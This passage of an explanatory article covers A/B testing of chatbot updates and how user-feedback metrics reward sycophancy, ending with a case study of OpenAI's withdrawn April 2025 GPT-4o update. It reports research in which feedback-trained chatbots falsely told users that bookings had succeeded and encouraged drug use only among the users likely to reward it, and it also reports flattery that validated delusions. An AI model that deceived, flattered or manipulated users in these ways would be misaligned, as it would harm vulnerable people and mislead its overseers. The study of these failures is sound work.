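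ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time of OpenAI's estimate. The Decoder calculated that 0.07% of them is about 560,000 people, so a rise of a fifth would affect 112,000 more people every week. Even with the imperfect classifier, the two arms together would contain 1.4% of the users. A company with that many users can detect changes in very rare harms, provided it measures them. OpenAI said its test of the GPT-4o update lacked the right signals for sycophancy.

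Smaller services do have too few users for some tests. If a service had 7,000 users similar to ChatGPT's in each arm, each arm would contain about five people with possible signs of psychosis or mania. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes a customer-service assistant tested on about 1,330 users per arm. The share of problems that people solved without human help rose by 5.1 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from −2 to +12. With an interval that wide, the test could reliably detect only gains of about 10 points or more. When the company expanded the test, the measured gain was smaller and the estimate more precise.

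The number of users a test needs also depends on how much a metric varies from person to person. For metrics such as messages per user, Unofficial Google Data Science's *Variance and significance in large-scale online services* (2016) gives a rule in which the sample size grows with c²/f², where c is the standard deviation divided by the average and f is the relative change to detect. If the standard deviation is three times the average, as it might be when a few people send thousands of messages, detecting a 1% change at the usual power takes 16 × 9 / 0.0001, or 1.44 million users per arm. A test can be large enough for one metric and far too small for another, so the planning has to cover the guardrail metrics as well as the main one.

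### Checking too often and stopping too soon

Staff who check the results each day and stop at the first significant difference will get too many false alarms. If the two versions are identical, one check at the 5% level produces a false alarm 5% of the time. Ten evenly spaced checks raise the chance to about 19%, because random variation can cross the threshold at any of them.

Sequential tests let staff check results repeatedly by requiring stronger evidence at each check than a single check would need. With ten checks, a common design requires a result that would occur by luck only about 1% of the time, which keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. The test needs up to 30% more users if it runs its full length. Staff can also set a looser threshold for stopping an update that seems harmful and rule out stopping early for one that seems to help, because a false alarm about harm only delays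 the update, while a false gain releases a useless or harmful update to everyone.

A test's length matters even when it has many users. Kohavi and Longbotham recommend at least one week, because people behave differently at weekends, and several more weeks after that. Users may try a new version eagerly because it is new (a novelty effect) or dislike it until they get used to it, and either reaction makes the first week's result differ from the lasting one. *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025), a seven-week trial of a nutrition chatbot, found that use declined steadily in all three groups, so first-week figures would have overstated lasting use of every version. Some measures, such as sessions per user, don't become more precise as a test runs longer, so a company has to add users to detect small changes in them.

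The usual remedy is to keep a small random group, called a long-run holdback group, on the old version after the release, sometimes for months. *Setting the duration of online A/B experiments* (2024) treats the length of a test and its size as separate choices, and studies tests that keep each person in the same arm throughout. A holdback of 1% at a service with 800 million users would contain 8 million people, 14 times the number per arm in the rare-state calculation with a perfect classifier. People in the group don't get any improvements from the update, so a company should not use a holdback for an urgent safety repair. If several updates are released while the same group stays on the old version, the comparison measures their combined effect.

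### Harm that the average hides

An update can improve the average and still hurt a minority. If satisfaction rises from 80 to 81 for 98% of users and falls from 80 to 60 for the other 2%, the average still rises to 80.6. Meta's character models sometimes answered in English when people wrote in Hindi, a fault that could be very common among Hindi speakers and barely affect a metric covering all users.

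Staff can look for such harm by analysing subgroups, for example by language, age of account or type of use. Each subgroup needs as many people as a whole test would, so a company needs about 12.7 million people per arm to detect the rise in thumbs-down ratings from 1% to 1.05% in a group that makes up 5% of users. Staff should define the groups from information collected before the test. If they identify distressed users by what people write during the test, and the update makes people more distressed, the groups in the two arms will no longer be comparable.

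Checking more groups or metrics makes it more likely that one will show a gain by chance, just as adding stop rules makes a false alarm more likely. A simple correction is to divide the 5% significance level by the number of metrics that could justify a release, so with five metrics, each is tested at the 1% level.

Guardrail metrics need a different kind of test. Staff often treat a guardrail as safe if the test shows no significant harm, but small tests are more likely to miss harm. Suppose the thumbs-down rate is 1% in the control group and 1.08% in the treatment group, with 100,000 users in each. The confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.01 to +0.17 percentage points, so the rise isn't significant, but it could be much bigger than the company would accept. In a non-inferiority test, the company decides in advance the largest loss it will tolerate, called the margin,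 and passes the guardrail only if the whole interval lies below it. With a margin of 0.05 points, this update would fail because the interval extends to 0.17.

*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) combines these ideas into one rule. A company releases an update only if at least one success metric improves and every guardrail passes its non-inferiority test. Adding guardrails doesn't make a harmful update more likely to be released, since it must pass all of them, but it does make a harmless update more likely to fail one by chance. If five independent guardrails each have 80% power, a harmless update passes all five only about a third of the time. The rule therefore divides the permitted 20% chance of rejecting a good update among the guardrails and the success test. With five guardrails, each test needs about 97% power, which takes nearly twice as many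 users as 80% power.

### Leaks between the arms

The comparison assumes that one person's version doesn't affect another person's results. Chatbots can break this assumption. A chatbot with memory saves facts from one conversation and uses them in the next, so if software assigns versions by conversation, the old version may use facts that the new one saved. People also share conversations with friends and colleagues, who may have the other version. If the new version needs much more computing power, it can slow down the old one on shared machines. These leaks usually make the two versions look more alike than they are, so staff underestimate the new version's effect.

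Assigning by user keeps the chatbot's memory of each person within one arm of the test. For people who work together, the company can assign whole workplaces to one version, which is called cluster randomisation. This makes the results less precise because colleagues' outcomes tend to be similar. With workplaces of 20 people and a modest correlation of 0.05 between colleagues' outcomes, the test needs 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95 times as many users for the same precision. The chatbot's memory also carries over from before the test, when everyone used the old version, so a new version's effect on that memory may take weeks to appear.

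### Testing people without asking them

Most people in an A/B test don't know they are in one. In March 2026 a paying user of Claude Code objected to tests of the tool's plan mode, in which the model sets out its steps before changing any code. According to a summary on the site Recoleta, the user complained that engineers couldn't tell whether worse results came from the model, a product change or the test group they were in, and asked Anthropic for more openness and a way to opt out. On the programmers' forum Hacker News, one commenter replied that A/B testing isn't wrong in itself if the test is well designed, but that making a model much less effective for a test is unacceptable. Another feared that hidden tests would undermine any study of whether Claude Code helps an organisation, because participants might have been given the worse version.

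A month later, users discovered a test from changes to Anthropic's public web pages, and people outside the test had to guess whether Claude Code would soon cost $100 a month. The test concerned price, not the model, and covered about 2% of new sign-ups. Anthropic reversed the page changes (Willison, 2026, *Is Claude Code going to cost $100/month?*).

The usual reply is that companies change their products anyway. Releasing an update to everyone also experiments on users, exposes more of them and leaves no control group for detecting any damage. Companies add that users accept testing in the terms of service, but that agreement may cover little. In the Ash test, users explicitly consented to the use of their de-identified data for research, while their assignment to a version rested on the terms of service alone.

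The reply is convincing when staff don't know which version is better and would otherwise release the new one to everyone. It is much weaker when a company expects the new version to be worse for users and wants to find out how much money it can save before they notice. People in a mental-health crisis also have more to lose from a bad version than people who want a recipe, and are less able to notice a change.

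An opt-out would meet part of the objection with a modest drawback. Random assignment among the people who remain still supports a causal claim about them, though the result may not hold for those who opted out. Professional users would probably opt out more often than others, so the company would learn less about the people who depend on the tool most. Once the company released the update to everyone, users who had opted out of the test would get it too, unless they had the option of staying on the old version.

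## What user-feedback metrics reward

An A/B test can show that users react better to a new version of a model, but not that the new version is better for them. The two usually go together because people dislike useless answers, but some answers please users without helping them. A company that both trains and tests its models on users' reactions can make such answers more common without noticing.

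### What a click, a choice and a return visit leave out

A thumbs-up records that one person liked one answer enough to click. People can click before they have acted on the answer. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe to take together can judge whether the reply was clear and kind, but probably not whether it was right, and a rating given before they take the medicines can't reflect what happens afterward. Because most people never click, ratings also provide little information about those who found a reply acceptable or gave up on it.

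A side-by-side choice records which of two answers a person preferred. It depends less than a thumbs-up does on how readily that person gives positive ratings. But people may not know the relevant facts, so they may prefer a confident wrong answer to a careful correct one. The choice also doesn't reveal faults that the two answers share. If both praise a poor business plan, the user cannot choose an answer that criticizes it.

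Return visits happen later than clicks and can be counted even for people who never rate a response, but they don't show why someone came back. People may return because the advice worked, because it failed and they need something else, or because they have come to depend on the chatbot.

### Feedback as reward and as test

A company can use feedback from users as a reward signal in training and as a test before launch. OpenAI used thumbs ratings in both ways for its April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

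Suppose, with invented numbers, that users come to a model with beliefs that may be mistaken, and the model either challenges them or agrees. People give a thumbs-up to 4% of the challenging answers and 6% of the agreeing ones. The challenging answers are accurate 90% of the time and the agreeing ones 50% of the time. The current version agrees in 20% of cases, so its thumbs-up rate is 0.2 × 6% + 0.8 × 4% = 4.4%, and its accuracy is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 90% = 82%. Training can then move the model in either direction:

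| Version | How often it agrees | Thumbs-up rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 20% | 4.4% | 82% |
| Trained on thumbs-up ratings | 60% | 5.2% | 66% |
| Trained to challenge every time | 0% | 4.0% | 90% |

If each user rates or ignores one answer, an A/B test needs about 10,500 users per arm to detect the rise in thumbs-up rate from 4.4% to 5.2%. The result would be statistically sound, because users did click thumbs-up more often. If training made the model agree every time, the thumbs-up rate would reach 6% and the test result would look even better, but accuracy would fall to 50%.

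A measure that was not used in training would reveal the damage. If staff checked 200 answers from each version against reliable sources, they could expect to find the 16-point drop in accuracy, with a 95% interval of about 8 to 24 points. Meta's live test revealed the damage in version 12 of its character model because it measured how much people used the characters, not the reward-model score that training had raised.

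Using paid raters for training and ordinary users for the A/B test helps only if the two groups make different mistakes. If both prefer answers that agree with them, the test still favours the version that agrees more.

### Whether people prefer flattery

The example assumes that people reward agreement even when it is wrong. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for that preference in 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset, in which paid workers had chosen the more helpful answer of each pair. The researchers used GPT-4 to compare the two answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. They then fitted a model of the workers' choices:

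P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃))

Each φ is +1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if answer B does and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the estimated weight of that feature in people's choices. The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices that the researchers had held back. No single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points, but matching the user's beliefs consistently had one of the strongest effects. Truthful answers also did better, other things being equal, so a reward built on this data favours both truthful answers and answers that agree with the user.

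Sharma and colleagues then tested the reward model behind Claude 2. They collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote answers that either corrected or endorsed them. The reward model scored a persuasive endorsement above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the error above the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the endorsement higher 45% of the time. Paid workers also tended to choose the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The researchers had picked each endorsement as the best of 4,096 attempts, so the endorsements were unusually persuasive. But the workers didn't hold the misconceptions themselves, and a user who did might be harder to convince of the correction.

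*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) studies what happens when a company trains a chatbot directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The experiments started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users and supply the ratings. In one setting, the chatbot's ticket-booking tool failed. The simulated users couldn't see the failure and disliked hearing about it, so after a few rounds of training the chatbot claimed that the booking had gone through.

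In a therapy setting, only 2% of the simulated users were likely to reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background information and encouraged them in behaviour such as drug use, while treating the other 98% properly. A company watching the average thumbs-up rate would see a small gain, and staff testing the model by hand would see nothing wrong unless they resembled the 2%. The trained models also often scored no worse than the originals on public tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

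The usual remedies worked poorly. Mixing in ordinary safety training improved the models' scores on the public tests, but they behaved almost as badly in the therapy setting. No real people took part, so the study shows what training on feedback can produce if some users reward bad answers, but not how many users do.

More recent evidence suggests the preference for agreement is weaker and more uneven than the 2023 results might imply. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, checked whether the user's claim was valid before treating agreement as a fault. In the Anthropic dataset, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment,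 a set of ratings from five countries. Agreement was often the right response because the user's claim was true.

The datasets differed most when the user was wrong. When a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3. Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute such differences partly to how each project collected its ratings. Chatbot Arena voters judge answers to their own questions, as people do when they rate answers in ChatGPT, whereas Community Alignment set out to study diverse values. Product ratings may therefore favour agreement with mistaken users more than ratings from a carefully designed panel do. Even a weak preference can matter, because training pushes a model towards the kind of answer that consistently scores higher.

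### How approval can hide harm

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. They then ran three experiments, with 2,405 people in total, to measure how flattering answers affect the people who receive them. In one, they randomly assigned 800 people to a chatbot that took their side or one that criticised them, and each person discussed a real conflict from their own life with it for eight rounds.

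People whose chatbot took their side rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers 9% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would use the chatbot again. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those the chatbot had criticised apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those it had supported. A company that measured only quality ratings and intention to return would have picked the chatbot that left people less willing to repair the relationship.

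The size of the effect depends on the comparison. In Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title, the researchers instructed the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Few companies would release a chatbot that harsh, and the effect would probably be smaller in a comparison with an even-handed one. The study asked people whether they would return but didn't observe whether they did.

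*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week experiment that assigned 1,364 people to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day. Across sessions, people with the flattering chatbot found the conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards than people with the neutral one. Over the three weeks, though, they reported less satisfaction with their real social lives (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The difference is small, and the flattering chatbot had no detectable effect on how much time people spent with others. But ratings collected at the end of any session would have favoured the flattering chatbot and would not have shown the lower satisfaction with social life.

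In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles without labels and choose one to continue with. People chose the flattering chatbot 54.6% of the time, compared with the one-third expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one more often cited objective advice.

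Approval can also miss very large differences in accuracy. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model, GPT-5.4-mini, four system prompts and tested how often it kept to correct answers when a user kept pushing back. They then had 200 people discuss policy questions with the four versions, with the following results:

| Version | Accuracy under pressure | Users' satisfaction |
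|---|---|---|
| Told to put accuracy before agreement | 81.9% | 3.76 out of 5 |
| No special instruction | 59.6% | 4.41 out of 5 |
| Told to be supportive and avoid direct criticism | 44.7% | No significant difference from the version with no special instruction |
| Told to agree even at the expense of facts | 8.7% | No significant difference from the version with no special instruction |

The most accurate version was the least popular, and users' ratings didn't distinguish a model that was right 59.6% of the time from one that was right 8.7% of the time. With only about 50 people per version, the study could have missed modest differences in satisfaction. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and satisfaction in different tasks, so their results don't show whether people would have preferred wrong answers to right ones in the same conversation. Their prompts changed the model's tone as well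 as its willingness to agree, and people may have disliked the accurate version's tone more than its honesty. A company could change the tone without making the model less accurate.

### Ranking models by public vote

Chatbot Arena, which later took the name LMArena, uses side-by-side choices to rank models from many companies. A visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes. Software converts the votes into a rating for each model, on a scale where the difference between two ratings predicts how often one will beat the other:

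P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Here R_A and R_B are the two models' ratings. A lead of 100 points means people choose the higher-rated model about 64% of the time. Companies advertise these ratings, which gives them a reason to train their models to win votes.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Chatbot Arena let a handful of companies test several versions privately and withdraw scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. The best score among many versions overstates the quality of the model that earned it. If 27 versions were equally good and each rating had a standard error of 10 points, the top score would be about 20 points above the true value on average, which implies a 53% win rate over an equally good model.

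Chatbot Arena's votes and prompts are also useful for training. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that Google had received 19.2% of all the site's data and OpenAI 20.4%. In its experiments, even limited extra data improved results on ArenaHard, a test built from the same kind of prompts, by up to 112% in relative terms. A model trained on such data may do well because it has learned what the site's visitors ask and like, and a ranking by those visitors can't show whether the model has improved more generally.

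A model's score from user votes may not apply to the version that is released. When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, it announced a high LMArena score for Llama 4 Maverick, but the score belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation. Developers could download only a different version, which LMArena voters had not yet rated and which ranked far lower when LMArena later added it.

### Return visits and the ChatGPT router

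Return rates are harder to inflate than ratings, because a person has to come back and not just click, but they are also hard to interpret. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) summarises a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues in which people who chose to use a chatbot more tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. This doesn't prove that use caused the outcome, since lonely people may seek out a chatbot. The link between use and improvement on the mental-health chatbot Ash has the same limitation. Still, a company can't assume that more return visits are good news, especially among people who use the product for emotional support.

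OpenAI's reversal on automatic routing shows how return rates can affect a decision about a whole product. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it added a router to ChatGPT that sent each question to either a fast model or a slower one that reasons before it answers. *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) reported within days that many users objected. The router did increase the use of reasoning models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said shortly after the launch that the share of people using them had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers.

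In December 2025 OpenAI stopped automatic routing on its free and low-cost Go plans, so users on those plans had to select a reasoning model themselves. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, a person familiar with the matter said the router had reduced daily active users because reasoning models can take minutes to respond. But OpenAI told WIRED that feedback showed free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience. The Decoder added that reasoning models cost more to run.

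If the unnamed source is right, the daily figure showed that some people came less often when they had to wait, but not that the slower answers were worse. Someone who gets a complete answer to a tax question after two minutes may have no reason to return the next day, while someone who gets a quick, wrong answer may return to fix the resulting problems. To find out whether users were better or worse off, OpenAI would have had to compare how often their problems were solved with and without the router. The daily figure also can't distinguish OpenAI's interest in keeping users from its interest in saving money, because both favoured the same decision.

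### What feedback catches that other checks miss

Users' reactions can reveal faults that a laboratory's own tests miss, as complaints to Anthropic did in 2025 and 2026. Users also don't reward unlimited flattery. In Naveed and Fain's study, neither flattering version pleased people significantly more than the version with no special instruction. Sharma and colleagues found that people usually preferred a well-explained correction.

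Some users recognise flattery and object to it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined users' posts about ChatGPT and found that about 1.29% of the discussions described a loss of trust because of sycophancy. One user wrote, "I can't trust its evaluation." In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people who answered specific questions about flattery rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.32 standard deviations more sycophantic than restrained ones, a very large difference. But when participants in the study by Cheng and colleagues described the chatbot in their own words, they called the flattering one objective about as often as the critical one. People seem able to notice flattery when asked about it directly, but thumbs ratings don't include that question.

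The alternatives to user feedback have weaknesses too. Paid raters get tired, work under time limits and often can't check facts, and an expert who can check them may still not know what the user needed. But Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about the rater who will score it, so it can't learn to target that person's weaknesses as it can with a user.

Language models that act as judges are cheap and consistent, but they can reward the same behaviour that users do. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that seemed likely to lead an automated judge to favour flattery. A small model trained with scoring instructions that stressed those values wrongly agreed with users 2.95 percentage points more often than one trained with instructions that played them down. Filtering can also replace one problem with another.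 When Williams and colleagues used a language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, their booking chatbot stopped lying that bookings had succeeded but learned to talk users out of booking.

### Ways to use feedback more safely

Cheng and colleagues argue that companies should train for long-term social outcomes as well as short-term satisfaction. A simple step would be for the app to ask people, a week after they received advice, whether they followed it and whether it worked. That would catch a recipe that failed or a computer fix that didn't last. It would work less well for personal advice, because flattery can change the standard people use to judge the result. Someone whose chatbot convinced them that they were right in a quarrel may still think a week later that the advice was good.

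An outcome survey avoids part of that problem by asking about the person's life, not the chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues found the drop in social satisfaction this way. The drop was about 0.2 standard deviations, and the usual sample-size formula for comparing averages gives 16 / 0.2², or about 400 completed surveys per arm. If only 5% of people answered, a company would have to ask 8,000 people in each arm, a tiny share of ChatGPT's users. The main difficulty, as with ratings, is that the people who answer may not be typical.

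Companies can also correct the feedback before they train on it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend collecting ratings from a more representative group and then balancing the data so that examples where the user was wrong carry enough weight. A company should also reserve at least one measure for the launch decision and keep it out of training. A survey question about flattery, for example, would stop being an independent check once the company began rewarding models for scoring well on it.

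A stricter proposal is to use feedback only as an alarm. A jump in thumbs-down ratings or a fall in return visits would halt a rollout until staff found the cause, but a gain would not count toward the decision to release. In the invented example, the version trained on thumbs-up ratings would get no credit for its 5.2% thumbs-up rate, and the accuracy check would count against it. The rule would also raise false alarms about honest models. The version that challenges users every time would lower the thumbs-up rate from 4.4% to 4.0%, although it is the most accurate of the three. Staff would have to read the conversations to learn whether users were reacting to a fault or to an unwelcome correction.

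## How the GPT-4o update of April 2025 passed its tests and was withdrawn

Two accounts explain why OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025 despite its own testers' doubts. OpenAI gave its account in a short post on 29 April and a longer one on 2 May. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), published in The New York Times that November, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs. The accounts agree on most events but differ on how clearly staff had warned about flattery before the release.

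### From candidate to rollback

OpenAI had last updated GPT-4o on 27 March 2025, with a version that staff called GG. Engineers then built many candidates to replace it, each with a slightly different training recipe, aiming to improve its science, coding, intuition and memory. The company A/B tested the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety tests with some users. One candidate, which staff called HH, stood out.

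OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Sam Altman wrote on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". OpenAI's release notes listed better timing in saving memories, better problem-solving in science and mathematics, and subtle changes that made the model more proactive. They did not mention the new use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings or any known weakness.

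Users complained right away. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. VentureBeat (2025) reported that the model described a joke plan to sell excrement on a stick as genius and suggested investing $30,000 in it. The model also praised the clarity and self-trust of a user who was pretending to have paranoid delusions.

By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. Late that night it changed the system prompt to quickly reduce the flattery. On Monday it began moving all traffic back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. The ChatGPT teams met that day to find the cause. OpenAI published its first explanation on Tuesday 29 April, when most users had been using HH for three or four days.

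### The suspected cause

In an "early assessment" on 2 May, OpenAI said it believed that changes to how the model used user feedback, memory and fresher data, among others, had together weakened the primary reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

Changes that look harmless individually could together teach a model to flatter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old mixture of signals scores a candid answer 0.20 points above a flattering one, and that each of three changes narrows the gap by 0.08. The candid answer still leads by 0.12 after one change and by 0.04 after two. After all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.04, so only the model trained with all three changes would learn to flatter. Staff who tested the changes one at a time would not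 have seen the gap narrowing, because none of their launch tests measured flattery.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a simpler diagnosis from Monday's meeting. The teams examined what went into HH and concluded that they had given too much weight to conversations that users liked. Both explanations could be right if the thumbs signal caused most of the flattery. Engineers could test this by retraining the model several times, leaving out one change each time, and measuring how much flattery remained. Neither of OpenAI's posts reports such an experiment.

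The role of memory is unclear too. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. The blog post *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* predicts a stronger effect, because a model with more information about a person can use it to choose answers that flatter them. OpenAI did not explain how fresher data might have contributed.

Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, understood the company to mean that it had rewarded a model for thumbs ratings for the first time, but OpenAI's wording is ambiguous. On 29 April the company described teaching its models with thumbs ratings as part of its usual method, and on 2 May it called the new signal "additional". If earlier models had also learned from such ratings without becoming this flattering, the weight OpenAI gave the new signal matters more than its decision to use thumbs ratings.

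OpenAI later attributed the problem to training, but for a day or so the system prompt also looked like a possible cause. According to Willison, Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI wrote after the Sunday patch that the model had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". After the rollback, Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's Model Behavior team, told Reddit users that system prompts are too blunt a tool to teach a model to disagree gracefully.

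### How each check missed the problem

OpenAI's offline evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good because none of them would have scored a model lower for flattering people. The company was researching emotional reliance and mirroring, in which a model copies the user's manner, but had not made that work part of the launch process. It was also already developing tests for sycophancy. Its Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, and it could have used a test Anthropic built in 2022 as an example. Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, said he hoped the company would now write a test for every goal in the Model Spec.

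OpenAI's selection process may have made flattery more likely. OpenAI first kept the versions that scored best for intelligence and safety, then used an A/B test to find the one users liked most. If the finalists were about equally capable but differed in how much they flattered people, the A/B test would tend to favour the most flattering one. Neither account describes how the losing candidates behaved, so this remains a possibility.

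The safety evaluations mostly tested for malicious use, but a sycophantic model can cause harm by agreeing with a user who means none. OpenAI later acknowledged that HH could validate doubts, fuel anger and urge impulsive actions. The evaluations' high-stakes questions could miss this behavior too, because it can occur in conversations where nobody asks an obviously high-stakes question.

In the A/B test, users seemed to like HH, but the test lacked signals that would have shown the flattery. The test may still have been right about people's preferences, because the complaints after the release came from OpenAI's most vocal users, and most people may have liked HH or noticed little. Jang said some users appreciated the outgoing, emoji-filled personality and others found it off-putting. OpenAI said it rolled the update back because the behaviour was disingenuous and a possible safety concern.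 It never claimed that the average user had disliked the model.

Public complaints are also an unreliable safeguard. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, argued that people noticed the flattery because GPT-4o was so bad at it. An update that flattered users more skilfully might have stayed in use.

OpenAI had a recent reason to be careful with measures of how often people use ChatGPT. In March 2025, a month before the HH launch, OpenAI and MIT researchers published findings from a survey of more than 4,000 users and a month-long study of 981 people. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The study could not show whether heavy use was the cause.

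Safety researchers at OpenAI considered encouraging people in very long sessions to take a break. They were unsure how hard to press the product team, and some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. The company dropped the idea and returned to it months later.

After the release, OpenAI's investigations team was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. The company could therefore detect complaints about flattery more easily than any harm the flattery caused.

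### Where the two accounts differ

| Point | OpenAI (May 2025) | Hill and Valentino-DeVries (November 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| A/B test | Users who tried the model gave positive signals | Users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back daily, according to four employees |
| Expert testers | Some felt the model was slightly off; some were more concerned about tone and style; hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy | The Model Behavior team found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language; staff set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy, according to three employees |
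| Decision | Positive user signals outweighed the testers' subjective doubts | Performance metrics won out over the team's judgement |
| Version restored | An earlier version with more balanced responses | GG, the March version, which Altman had also criticised |

The two descriptions of the A/B test are compatible, because OpenAI says it measures patterns of use, among other things, in such tests. But the Times account is more specific, and return visits were also a business goal. Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT in 2025, told the Times that OpenAI had hired an audience-measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used the chatbot. He said the move was controversial because staff had previously judged their work by whether it impressed people as research. By April 2025 the share of people who returned each day or week had become an important measure, and Turley was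 overseeing the GPT-4o update.

OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong defended the measure by saying that people return to ChatGPT when it is useful, though praise can also bring them back.

The accounts of the expert testing are harder to reconcile. Hill and Valentino-DeVries place the Slack channel before the launch decision in their narrative, but they don't date the channel or quote its messages. Staff could have discussed sycophancy there without recording it as a finding of the hands-on tests, in which case OpenAI's statement would be accurate but incomplete.

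The most important question is what the people who approved the launch had heard from testers. If they heard only that the model felt slightly off, OpenAI failed to identify the problem, and a good sycophancy test might have prevented the release. If they heard that the model was sycophantic, OpenAI knew what the problem was and launched anyway, so a new test would help only if a bad result could stop a launch. OpenAI called the decision "the wrong call" but did not say who made it.

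### The version that OpenAI restored

On 29 April OpenAI said users were back on a version with more balanced behaviour. But Altman had written on X that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality too sycophantic and annoying (quoted in Live Science, *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*). The last update before HH was GG, so his criticism also covered the version OpenAI had restored. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company didn't go back further because it would have lost GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

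*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, states that OpenAI instead returned to a model dated 20 November 2024. That is less likely, because OpenAI wrote on 2 May that it had restored "the previous GPT‑4o version", and it had released updates in January and March 2025, after the November model.

The rollback removed the most obvious flattery but may have left a milder form in place, because the problem had begun with an earlier version. In March, before OpenAI released HH to the public, Altman and other leaders had already received a wave of strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

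The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died. HH was in general use for only a few days, but the conversations the Times describes continued through the spring and summer, so serious problems arose with versions that OpenAI kept in service. The cases don't establish how much harm HH did, or whether ChatGPT caused each crisis.

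### Tests after the rollback

The first outside checks were informal. After the rollback, CNN (2025) asked ChatGPT whether it thought a reporter was a god. ChatGPT replied that there is no evidence that any human is literally a deity, but offered to explore the question as a metaphor. One sensible answer shows little about a fault that appears unevenly across conversations.

On 8 May, in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (sjadler, 2025), Adler asked whether the restored version was really fixed, and what a sycophancy test would have shown if OpenAI had run one before the launch. Adler, who had led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, thought the company should certainly have tested for sycophancy. But a test on which HH scored well would not have prevented the release.

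A later experiment suggests why that could happen. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 in the ChatGPT interface and through the API. They used a language model to play a user who brought up conspiracy theories, delusions or pseudo-science. Each of the 56 conversations ran for 20 turns, and two research assistants scored the replies for good behaviour, such as pushing back, and bad behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion.

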